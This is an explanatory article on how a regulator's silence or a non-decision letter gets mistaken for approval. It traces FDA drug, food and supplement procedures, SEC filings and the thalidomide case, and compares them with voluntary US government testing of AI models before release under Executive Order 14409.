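# When a regulator's silence is read as approval: food, drugs, securities and the review of AI models before release

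## Predeployment review of AI and the legal meanings of silence

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration gave OpenAI the "green light" in July 2026 for a broad release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that no such permission "is required or granted".

Predeployment review is the testing or examination of an AI model by a government body before the developer releases it. In the United States it is voluntary, and the officials who do it do not issue licences. Yet when a developer gives the government a model, waits, hears no objection and then releases it, the process looks to outsiders much like getting permission. Regulators of food, drugs, medical devices and securities have faced the same problem for decades. A firm files papers with an agency, the agency raises no objection or sends a letter without making a decision, and customers, reporters and sometimes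 courts soon describe the product as approved.

Regulatory silence is the absence of an objection, decision or finding from a regulator that has received a filing or had access to a product. Its meaning depends on the applicable law, which varies a good deal.

### What a firm can get from a regulator

Most of the older examples come from two American agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees drugs, medical devices and most food. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the sale of stocks, bonds and other investments, chiefly by making sellers disclose what investors need to know. Between them they produce nearly every kind of official output that people confuse with approval:

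- Approval: a regulator's affirmative decision that a product meets a legal standard, without which no one may sell it. A drug company may not market a new drug until the FDA has approved its application.
- Clearance: permission to sell that rests on a narrower finding. The FDA clears a new blood-pressure monitor after finding it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.
- Notification: the firm tells the regulator before selling and may go ahead unless the regulator objects. The maker of a new food-packaging plastic notifies the FDA and may sell it after 120 days if the agency has not objected.
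- Non-objection: a reply in which the regulator raises no objection and makes no finding of its own. In a no-questions letter, FDA staff write that they have no questions about a firm's own conclusion that a food ingredient is safe.
- No-action: a statement by agency staff that they would not recommend enforcement if a firm acts as it has described. SEC staff write to a fund that they would not recommend a case against it over a planned transaction.
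- Registration: the entry of a firm or product in an official file. A factory that makes medical devices registers with the FDA, which passes no judgment on the devices by listing the factory.

These procedures differ in who evaluates the product and what they conclude. For an approval, agency staff examine the evidence and reach a conclusion about the product. For a clearance, they conclude that the device resembles another one. Under a notification rule, the firm supplies the conclusion and the agency has a chance to dispute it. In a no-action letter, staff say little about the product itself and predict what they would recommend to the commissioners, who remain free to disagree. Registration may involve no evaluation by anyone.

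Procedures do not always match these labels. A company that sells shares to the public files what securities law calls a registration statement, but by default the statement takes effect after a set number of days unless the SEC intervenes, so it works much like a notification.

### Three legal effects of silence

Suppose a firm has filed and the regulator has not answered. Legislators have three options for what happens next.

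The law can let a product go ahead when the regulator is silent. The packaging rule works this way. Once 120 days pass, the company can sell the product as if the agency had signed an approval, so the agency must act within that time to stop it. The company gets the same right to sell whether the agency studied the filing and liked it or never read it.

A regulator's silence can keep a product off the market. The statute on new drugs gives the FDA 180 days to act on an application, but a company gains no right to sell if the agency misses the date. The company can complain or sue for a decision. Hardly anyone mistakes silence for approval under a rule like this, because the product is not on sale.

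A law can also give silence no legal effect. For decades an American food company could decide for itself that an ingredient was "generally recognized as safe", sell it, and choose whether to tell the FDA. If it told the FDA and heard nothing back, its right to sell was unchanged, and the agency could still act later if the ingredient proved harmful.

Silence has the least legal force under this last arrangement and is probably the easiest to misread. The product is on sale and the government has examined it, but no rule defines what the examination means, so the audience has to interpret it. American predeployment review of AI fits this arrangement, at least formally.

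### Permission to sell and a finding of safety

Legal permission concerns what the state may do to a firm if it sells a product. A finding of safety is a claim about the product, which may be true or false, that someone reached by examining evidence. A legislature can base permission on anything it likes, including the passage of 120 days, but it cannot create a finding of safety that way, because someone has to examine the evidence and reach a conclusion.

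An approved drug comes with both a finding and a permission. FDA staff have concluded that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, which does not mean it is harmless, and the company may sell it. Shares in a public offering come with permission alone, since the SEC does not judge whether they are a good investment. A finding can also come without permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 with its weights open for anyone to download, and did not need the consent of the American government testers who then completed an assessment of it.

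Permission to sell a product implies that someone found it safe only where the law makes that finding a condition of permission. In the United States, the law does this for prescription drugs, but not for packaging plastics, food ingredients, securities or AI models. People understandably confuse permission with a finding of safety because prescription drugs are the case they know best.

A reviewer's silence is still some evidence that a product is sound if the reviewer was competent, looked hard, and would have objected on finding a problem. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the reviewer was to notice a problem and object to it, and a statute cannot settle that by declaring the product lawful.

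### The bodies that test AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its new name and purpose in June 2025. The name has since changed again. NIST's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though news items on the page still use "CAISI".

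According to that page, the center leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Drug reviewers do not usually have a second job of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI signed early testing agreements, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI cannot license a model or forbid its release.

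The center's independence is in some doubt. In November 2026, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center had no permanent leader.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart, is a government body that tests AI models, often before release, but has no power to license them. NIST lists a joint predeployment exercise by the two bodies from when both still had "Safety" in their names.

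### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had rejected a more ambitious draft hours before its planned signing on May 21, reportedly after the former White House AI czar David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Most of the signed order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government and private computer systems. Section 3 covers the review of new models.

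Section 3(a) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The classified process therefore runs alongside CAISI's unclassified testing, under different management.

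The director of the NSA is usually taken to be the official who decides whether a particular model is covered, and the text mostly supports this reading. The passage on the threshold is followed by the sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with several other officials. Read strictly, "such a determination" means setting the threshold. Under section 3(b), developers "engage the Federal Government to determine" whether a given model meets it, and no official is named for that step. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu interprets the text as giving the NSA director both powers, and objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, while nobody outside has the standing to catch a mistake.

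On either reading, the tests measure how capable a model is at cyber operations, not whether it is safe to release. A model that scores below the threshold has only fallen outside a category based on cyber risk, which doesn't cover other risks such as biological and chemical weapons. A score above the threshold is a finding of sorts, but if anything it is a finding that the model is dangerous.

Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to covered models "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" them to "other trusted partners". Trusted partners are outside organisations that get a model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the government helps to choose them. The 30 days lead up to the release to those partners, and the order sets no interval before release to the public.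 Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered access for two days would be within the wording.

The 30 days in the order are counted back from a date the developer picks and bind nobody, unlike a waiting period, which is a fixed number of days after a filing during which a firm must hold back and the regulator may object. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the access period. This advice is sensible, but it also makes an optional step begin to look like a stage that every product goes through.

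Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. The clause limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. It is therefore narrower than the White House official in the July dispute suggested when, in Axios's paraphrase, the official cited the order as barring any such requirement. The Commerce Department had used one of its own powers that same June, when, Axios reported, it banned foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models and in effect forced the models off the market.

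Section 3(c) states that developers do not need permission. It does not address what a completed review means or stop a developer from advertising one as a government endorsement. It is therefore not a non-approval clause, meaning a law, rule or printed statement that a filing, a review or silence is not an approval.

### What the order leaves open

A developer might give the government a covered model on March 1, plan to release it to trusted partners on March 31, and have heard nothing by that morning. The order has no provision that turns this silence into permission, and the developer doesn't need permission, because it was already free to release the model on March 1. The order also has no provision on whether the government may ask for more time, what form an objection would take, who would send it, or what the developer would have to do in response.

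The period probably has a fixed length to protect the developer's schedule by limiting what the government asks for, so its end need not mean anything more. Even that limit is weak, because under section 5 no one has a right to enforce the order in court.

So the silence has no legal effect, but it may matter in practice. Three weeks after the signing, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American AI company. A developer that knows about the request may well prefer to wait for a sign of approval. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the full title of *The Many Open Questions*.

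The framework could have filled the gaps, but the White House completed it without publishing it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The White House later declined to produce key documents after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The contents that sources described that August in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) do not cover how a review ends.

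The order has equally little detail on results. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not require them to publish anything, answer by a deadline, or issue a letter when a review ends. Even the FDA's no-questions letter, which decides nothing, is a dated document that outsiders can read and quote against anyone who exaggerates it.

CAISI reviews models on a separate track, but the public record of those reviews is limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements CAISI's predecessor made with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing. In the weeks after the order, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Gizmodo's *White House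 Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter urging the White House to let the center publish where possible. The assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released two weeks after the order, did appear on NIST's site, so the halt was not total.

An outsider therefore learns little about a government review from the release of the American model involved. The reviewers may have tested the model and found nothing, found something and told the developer in private, or run out of time. The model may also have fallen below the secret threshold and never gone through the classified review. The Congressional Research Service warns of such coverage gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to identify the risks.

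## Waiting periods that let a product go ahead when the regulator does nothing

A waiting period begins on the day the regulator receives a filing. If officials find the filing inadequate, they can ask for more data, and the period usually restarts when the firm sends it. If they do nothing, the period ends and the firm may go ahead.

Suppose a company files on March 1 under a 60-day rule, so the waiting period ends on April 30. On April 20 a reviewer writes that the animal studies are incomplete. The company sends the missing studies on June 1, which restarts the 60 days and gives the reviewer until July 31. The power to restart the period probably matters more than its length. A reviewer with doubts can use it to hold a product back for as long as the doubts last, but if the reviewer overlooks the file, the product goes ahead when the period ends.

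American law has used such waiting periods for new drugs, drug trials, food packaging and dietary supplements. Medical devices have a 90-day period, and share offerings have a 20-day one. The consequences of a period ending without action by the regulator differ by product.

### New drugs from 1938 to 1962

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies file evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Congress passed it after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Under the Act, an application became "effective" after 60 days unless the FDA acted to stop it. "Effective" meant only that the application was in force. Companies did not have to show that the drug worked.

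Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who reviewed applications under this rule, recalled in a memoir published by the FDA that a drug "automatically became approved" if the reviewers had no objection or "if we forgot that the 60 days had elapsed". The statute did not call such a drug approved, but Kelsey did, even though she knew the deadline could pass simply because reviewers forgot it.

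On the 59th day after an application arrived, the FDA reminded reviewers to make sure a letter had gone out if they had concerns. Kelsey had heard that one application slipped through anyway. When she arrived, the agency had twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, some of them half-time.

### How thalidomide stayed off the American market

Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960. About a month later her supervisors gave her an application for thalidomide, a sedative that had been selling widely in Europe for about three years. They expected a sleeping pill to be easy work for their newest reviewer. The applicant, the American firm Richardson-Merrell, had licensed the drug from its German maker and hoped to have it on sale by Christmas, when sedatives apparently sold well.

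Three people reviewed the file, and each found something wrong. Lee Geismar, a chemist who read German, caught mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, raised a question about absorption. Animals took up very little of the drug, so the large doses they survived were weak evidence that it was safe. Kelsey read the human studies, about thirty doctors' reports, and found most of them closer to testimonials than to research. Any one of the three could hold the application by objecting. They judged it "incomplete in many respects", as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts.

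Calling the application incomplete restarted the 60-day waiting period, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes, without approving or rejecting the application. The company sent more material, and the reviewers found deficiencies in that too. In WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), the FDA historian John Swann says that the waiting period restarted several times. Reviewers were not supposed to use this to stall. They had to specify what was missing, and Kelsey thought it "not sporting" to leave an application unread and then call it incomplete as the 60 days ran out.

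The extra time let Kelsey find a problem that was not in the file. Early in 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor who had seen painful nerve damage in patients on long courses of thalidomide. She asked the company about it, and then about pregnancy, because a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within a few months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine. The company had no adequate study and offered to put a warning on the label. On November 30, 1961, the company told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing the drug after reports of a possible link to birth defects. The company withdrew its own application the following March, 18 months after filing it under a 60-day rule.

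The FDA objected to thalidomide before anyone there knew that it causes birth defects. Kelsey wrote that the agency's objections were "really on theoretical grounds", since the company had not produced evidence that the drug was safe. If the three reviewers had not responded by the first deadline, thalidomide could lawfully have gone on sale in the United States before Christmas 1960 under an "effective" application.

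The waiting period also applied only to sales. Richardson-Merrell had given the FDA a list of thirty or forty doctors who were testing thalidomide, but it had sent the drug to many others. Those doctors heard that the drug would soon be on sale and that they didn't need to worry much about keeping records. The FDA learned how far the drug had spread only after the company withdrew its application.

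### The 1962 amendments and the older drugs

Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) ended the automatic approval of new drugs when a waiting period ran out. Since then nobody may sell a new drug without "an approval" in force. The government has 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the company a hearing, and the company must now show that the drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. The current rules still include a 60-day period, but according to the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA uses it to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, and the 180 days start only afterwards.

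Congress also had to decide what to do with the drugs already on the market. Under section 107 of the amendments, any application that was "effective" on the day before the law took effect counted as "approved" from then on. Some of those applications had been carefully reviewed for safety, but at least one, if what Kelsey heard was right, had become effective only because the waiting period ended before the regulator acted. The new law gave both the same status without another review of the drugs, so in this case the regulator's silence legally became approval.

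The conversion was partly provisional. For two years, the FDA could not withdraw these approvals for lack of effectiveness in the uses already on the label. After that it could, and it engaged the National Academy of Sciences to help review the old drugs. By 1984, the FDA had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products not effective.

That is nearly a third, but it is little evidence of how well the 60-day rule had screened for danger, because the FDA had judged these drugs for safety alone and the later review tested whether they worked. It is better evidence that a doctor in 1961 would have been wrong fairly often to assume that a drug worked because its application had taken effect.

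An old filing could make a company's drugs subject to the new standard, as happened in a dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 1973. The FDA had withdrawn the applications for a firm's drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant extract, after the firm submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies of whether they worked. The firm argued that the 1962 law exempted its products as old drugs. It lost because the exemption covered only drugs that had no application in effect, and the firm had sold its drugs under such applications.

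The 1938 Act also barred companies from stating or suggesting, in labels or advertisements, that an application for a drug was effective. A company could therefore sell a drug because 60 days had passed, but it could not use that fact as a selling point. In 1962 Congress changed the wording so that the ban also covered claims about an "approval". Congress repealed the ban in section 421 of the FDA Modernization Act, *Public Law 105–115* (1997).

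For its first 24 years, the ban stopped companies from advertising a status that their drugs might have gained only because the waiting period had run out. It was still in force for another 35 years, when it mostly stopped companies from reporting a decision that the FDA had really made. There is less reason to forbid such a claim today, because a company that says the FDA approved its new drug is telling the truth.

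### Clinical trials that may start after 30 days

The Modernization Act also put a waiting period for trials in people into the statute. A company that wants to test a new drug files an investigational new drug application containing its laboratory and animal data and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", an order not to start.

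A lapse here gives the company much less than it did under the 1938 rule, because the company may give the drug to volunteers in the trial but may not sell it. The review is also narrower. Reviewers consider whether the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk, so they may let through a drug that later proves useless or too dangerous to market. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites an estimate that 90 percent of drugs that enter human trials never reach approval.

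Companies often announce this stage as "FDA clearance" of the application, and some announce "FDA approval" to start a trial. The FDA sometimes writes within the 30 days that a study may proceed, but an investor cannot tell from the word "clearance" whether the company received such a letter or the FDA just didn't impose a hold. The word also has an established meaning for medical devices, where it refers to a finding about the product, and readers probably carry some of that meaning over to drug trials.

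### Food packaging and dietary supplements

Two further clocks, both for things that people swallow or that touch their food, treat a lapse in nearly opposite ways.

Congress created the 120-day waiting period for packaging in the Modernization Act. It covers "food-contact substances", such as plastics, coatings and adhesives that may leave traces in food. To stop a manufacturer from selling a substance for the use it described, the FDA must determine within the 120 days that the company has not shown the use to be safe, and must tell the company so. Without a notification or some other authorization, the substance would be an unlawful food additive, so the sale becomes legal because the 120 days pass without an objection.

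This permission covers only the company that filed. A rival that makes an identical plastic has to file its own notification and wait another 120 days. Limiting the permission to one seller would make little sense if the end of the waiting period were a finding about the plastic.

The comparable rule for dietary supplements covers "new dietary ingredients", meaning those not sold in the United States before October 15, 1994. A company must notify the FDA 75 days before selling such an ingredient, unless it was already present in the food supply in the same chemical form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirement for premarket notification*, the FDA acknowledges receipt and gives the company its filing date. If the company later sends in a substantive amendment, the FDA assigns a new date and the 75 days begin again. Under paragraph (f), the agency's failure to respond "does not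 constitute a finding" that the ingredient or the supplement is safe.

Congress requires a supplement company to have evidence that the ingredient "will reasonably be expected to be safe" and to give the FDA 75 days' notice. Waiting out the 75 days satisfies only the notice requirement. If the evidence is poor, selling the supplement is still illegal after the wait, and the FDA can still act against it. A packaging company, by contrast, gains a legal right to go ahead when its waiting period ends.

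When the FDA issued the rule, in *Premarket Notification for a New Dietary Ingredient* (1997), it rejected a commenter's request to let a company start selling early if the agency finished its review and had "no concern". The FDA replied that the commenter had misunderstood the process. A company does not have to submit a comprehensive safety review, so a notification is unlikely to give the agency a basis for finding no concern. The process is better at identifying ingredients that do raise concern, and the FDA will tend to contact the companies whose notices look worrying.

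That last remark implies that silence carries some information. If worrying notices tend to get a reply, a notice without one is somewhat less likely to be worrying. But reviewers can respond only to what the company sends them. Another commenter complained that under the proposed rule a company could knowingly sell a product with documented ill effects, as long as it sent the FDA articles about the benefits. The agency answered that the statute requires a company to submit only the basis for its own conclusion and does not require a complete search of the literature. The FDA said it expected companies to consider reports of harm and warned that deliberately leaving out evidence of a significant risk could be a crime, but it did not think it had the power to set a minimum standard of evidence.

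The agency rejected a request to let sellers leave out the amount of the ingredient in the product, because no one can judge safety without knowing that amount. Its example was selenium, a mineral that people need in small quantities but that is toxic in large ones. The agency estimated that preparing a notification would take about 20 hours and cost $410, not counting the company's own work on safety.

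Companies wanted to know when their 75-day waiting period would end, and a commenter asked the FDA to confirm the filing date in writing. The FDA agreed but cautioned that an acknowledgment of receipt is not a finding of safety. Every company that files therefore gets a dated letter from the FDA about its ingredient, which resembles an endorsement but confirms only that the FDA received the filing on that date.

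Outsiders cannot check the evidence when doing so would be most useful. The FDA keeps a notification confidential for 90 days after filing, but the company may start selling the product after 75. The product can therefore be on sale for about two weeks before outsiders can see the notification.

FDA's *Dietary Supplement Labeling Guide* (2005) repeats the agency's position for companies in question-and-answer form. One question is whether no response means that the FDA finds a product safe, and the answer begins with "No". This non-approval clause is clear, but a shopper will almost certainly never see it, because it appears in a regulation and a guide for manufacturers.

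### What deadlines do to reviewers

A deadline may also change the review itself. The best evidence comes from drug reviews, for which Congress introduced a different kind of deadline in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies pay fees that support the FDA's reviewing staff, and in return the agency aims to finish 90% of reviews on time. The target for an ordinary drug was 12 months and later 10, and it is six months for a "priority" drug, one that offers a significant improvement on existing treatments. If the FDA misses the date, the drug still can't go on sale without approval, but the agency risks losing the fee money. Research on these deadlines is therefore about hurried decisions, and is only indirect evidence about products that go ahead because the regulator did nothing.

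Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the study that began the argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, they found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that got more time. The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter to the journal and published new numbers, but he maintained that the conclusion stood and said the FDA's own records also contained errors.

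KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised figures: 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 percent chance of being flagged for a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs. Reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably, so the dispute over data errors mattered.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more drugs in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first examined the timing of approvals for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, estimating the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this chance was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. It stayed high in the seventh month and fell to about a twelfth of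 its peak by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the 12-month target and moved to month 10 when the target was shortened to 10 months.

They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of later getting a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, were 3.27 times those for other drugs. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that these problems arise because staff run short of time at the end of the process, when they should be working out warnings and plans for managing risk.

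Clark Nardinelli, an FDA official who had already challenged the 2008 study, also disputed the new study's safety result in a formal comment with Schick and Lanthier, *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that the data set still contained several clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding plausible controls, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

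Cohen and colleagues studied drug approvals around dates that have no legal force. In a data set covering the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave 18.64 percent of all drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of serious harm, including deaths. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and the pattern was stronger in years when a regulator had approved relatively few drugs before December. Cohen and colleagues argue that the surges probably occur because reviewers like to finish pending work before these dates.

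The researchers' measure of harm has weaknesses, some of which they discuss. Adverse-event reports are incomplete, and a popular drug draws more of them because more people take it. The researchers also cannot observe how patients benefit from getting a drug sooner, so their rough estimate that hurried review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year does not subtract those benefits. The estimate is also very uncertain.

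The evidence that approvals bunch before a deadline looks strong, because the pattern is visible in the approval dates. The published criticism is of the finding that these drugs are more dangerous, which is less certain. The 2012 estimates are large but rest on few bad outcomes, and people with access to the FDA's records could not reproduce them. The December study makes the general idea more plausible but does not settle the dispute about formal deadlines.

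It is harder to judge how far any of this applies to a rule under which silence lets a product through. An overworked reviewer in Kelsey's day could send a letter calling the application incomplete, which gave the reviewer another 60 days and returned the work to the company. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection just before a deadline often does much the same now, at less risk to the FDA's reputation than a bad approval. But the reviewer must have read enough of the file to list its faults. A reviewer in Kelsey's day who had not read that much could let the 60 days run out without signing anything, and the drug would go on sale.

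## "No questions" letters for food ingredients, modified crops and cultivated meat

A company that tells the FDA about a new food ingredient today usually gets a signed letter, which the agency posts online. In 1961, a company whose drug application took effect because 60 days had passed had no FDA decision to show customers. FDA staff word the food letter so that it contains no finding of safety, but it comes from the government and helps sell the ingredient.

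### Why a company may decide for itself

In the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before adding a new substance to food. The company must show with reasonable certainty that the substance will do no harm, and the FDA then issues a regulation specifying how companies may use it. Congress did not want to require studies of substances like table salt, so it excluded from the definition of "food additive" any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe for its intended use. Regulators and companies call such a substance GRAS, for "generally recognized as safe".

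A GRAS ingredient is not a food additive, so it does not need approval, and Congress did not require any official to confirm that an ingredient qualifies. PBS News reported that this gap has let companies decide for themselves, without informing the FDA, for nearly 70 years. A company that wrongly decides that an ingredient qualifies is selling an unapproved additive. The FDA can issue a public warning or act to stop distribution, but only after it learns that the ingredient is in use.

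A Texas congressman, Dies, raised the weak point before Congress passed the law. *FDA's Approach to the GRAS Provision* (Gaynor, Bonnette and colleagues, 2006) quotes him asking "who is an expert?" and how many experts would have to agree. The FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, replied that the agency had used the same language since 1938 and had handled more than 10,000 new drug applications under it. That was a fair answer for drugs whose makers had sent in applications, but it did not help with ingredients whose makers would send in nothing.

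The test is strict on paper. Under the FDA's *Regulatory Framework for Substances Intended for Use in Human Food* (2017), a company relying on scientific studies needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as an additive approval would require. The key evidence must also be generally available, usually published, so that experts generally can reach the same conclusion. An ingredient does not qualify if they would need a trade secret to do so. A company can instead rely on the ingredient's common use in food before 1958, which requires less scientific evidence.

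To qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), a new ingredient has to be both safe and widely known to be safe, which is more than the FDA asks of an additive. Many companies hire a few specialists, known as a GRAS panel, to review the evidence and give an opinion. The company may then start selling the ingredient without sending that opinion to the FDA.

### From opinion letters to notices

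Many companies wanted to hear from the FDA anyway. In the 1960s they wrote to ask whether their conclusions were justified, and officials replied with informal "opinion letters". These letters did not bind the agency, and often only the company that had asked could see them.

In 1969 the FDA removed cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners, from its own list of GRAS substances after research linked them to bladder tumors in rats. President Nixon ordered the agency to re-examine the other substances that it and the industry had presumed safe. The opinion letters were an obstacle to this review. According to the regulation in eCFR's *Opinion letters on food additive status*, copies of many letters "may no longer be in the file", and the agency could not recheck the substances without knowing their names and uses.

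In April 1970, the FDA revoked all the letters in which it had told a company that its substance was safe, was GRAS or otherwise needed no approval. Until then, a company could have shown a customer such a letter even if the FDA could not find its own copy. The revocation did not cover letters that had classified a substance as a food additive. A company that wanted a new opinion had until July 23 to send the agency a copy of the old one.

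Under the next system, the FDA made actual findings. From 1972 a company could petition the agency to "affirm" that a use of its ingredient was GRAS. The agency published the petition, took comments, reviewed the evidence and, if satisfied, issued a regulation with a detailed explanation. Gaynor and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, report that company petitions completed after August 1990 generally took more than six years.

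In 1997 the FDA proposed to replace petitions with notices. A company would send in its own conclusion and the reasons for it, and the agency would reply by letter. Gaynor and colleagues found that the FDA took a mean of 162 days to answer the first 177 notices. Much of the time saved came from dropping the rulemaking, which also meant that the FDA no longer made its own finding.

The FDA ran the new system as a pilot for 19 years before making it permanent in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016). That rule gives reviewers 180 days to answer, with a possible extension of 90. Unlike the 120-day wait for food packaging, this deadline doesn't affect the right to sell, so a company may start selling while the FDA is still reading its notice.

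### What the letter commits the FDA to

The 2016 rule includes the FDA's standard wording for a no-questions letter, which runs to three sentences.

In the first sentence, the FDA says it considered "the information provided by the notifier" (the company) and other information available to the agency. It does not claim to have tested anything. It then says it "has no questions at this time regarding the notifier's conclusion" that the substance is GRAS under the conditions of its intended use. The conclusion is therefore the company's, and "at this time" leaves the FDA free to change its mind. The letter also applies only to the intended use, so one about a protein in snack bars would not cover the same protein in infant formula.

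In the second sentence, the FDA states that it "has not affirmed the GRAS status" of the substance. This means the agency has not approved the substance, but the wording is meant for specialists. "Affirmed" refers to the rulemaking procedure of 1972, and a buyer who has never heard of that procedure could easily miss the meaning. The standard letter does not contain the word "approval", but the FDA states more plainly in its *Frequently Asked Questions About GRAS* (2016) that its response to a notice "is not an approval".

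The third sentence reminds the company that it has a "continuing responsibility" to make sure its ingredients are safe and lawful.

Some companies had asked for stronger wording, in which the FDA would write that it "finds" substantial evidence of safety or that the notice "provides a sufficient basis" for the company's conclusion. The FDA rejected both. It explained that a notice contains the company's conclusion, not a finding by the agency, and that "provides a sufficient basis" would imply that the agency was taking responsibility for that conclusion.

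The refusal is a little awkward, because the FDA uses nearly the same phrase in its unfavorable letters, where it tells the company that the notice "does not provide a sufficient basis" for concluding that the substance is GRAS. Reviewers decide whether the basis is sufficient for every notice, but the agency puts the answer in writing only when it is no. A no-questions letter therefore presumably means that they did not find the basis insufficient.

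Other commenters wanted the letter to disclose that the FDA had not conducted a substantive review. The agency rejected this as well, because its review is substantive and sometimes considers information beyond what the company sent. The letter is therefore not a rubber stamp, although it is not an approval either.

The FDA acknowledged that readers could take a no-questions letter to mean that the company's conclusion was also the agency's own. One commenter suggested writing to companies only when there was a problem, so that nobody would mistake a reply for an independent review. The FDA kept the letters because it wanted a public record of each evaluation, and it relied on careful wording to prevent misreading.

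The letter's wording has a limited effect on buyers who want reassurance. Commenters reported that makers of finished foods had been reluctant to use an ingredient unless the FDA had stated that it saw no problem with the notice. A purchasing manager at a bakery chain may understand that the letter is not an approval and still refuse to buy an ingredient without one. That manager's suppliers then need the letter to make a sale, though the law does not require it.

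### When the company stops the review

If reviewers find a problem, they usually contact the company before replying. A short clarification may resolve it. If not, the company can ask the FDA to "cease to evaluate" the notice. The agency normally agrees and sends a letter confirming that it has stopped. The letter's standard text gives the date of the company's request and does not mention safety.

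People often call such a notice withdrawn, but the FDA avoids the word because the papers stay in its files. The company keeps whatever right it had to sell the ingredient. A chart by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2024) shows a path from a withdrawn notice straight back to the market through what the group calls "secret GRAS".

The FDA published counts for its human-food program that show how far this exit replaced open refusals:

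| Years | Cease-to-evaluate letters | Insufficient-basis letters |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1998–2002 | 16 | 16 |
| 2003–2009 | 31 | 0 |
| 2010–2015 | 48 | 1 |

From 2003 through 2015, the FDA openly refused one notice and stopped reviewing 79 others at the companies' request. Someone who counted only the refusals would conclude that reviewers almost never found anything wrong.

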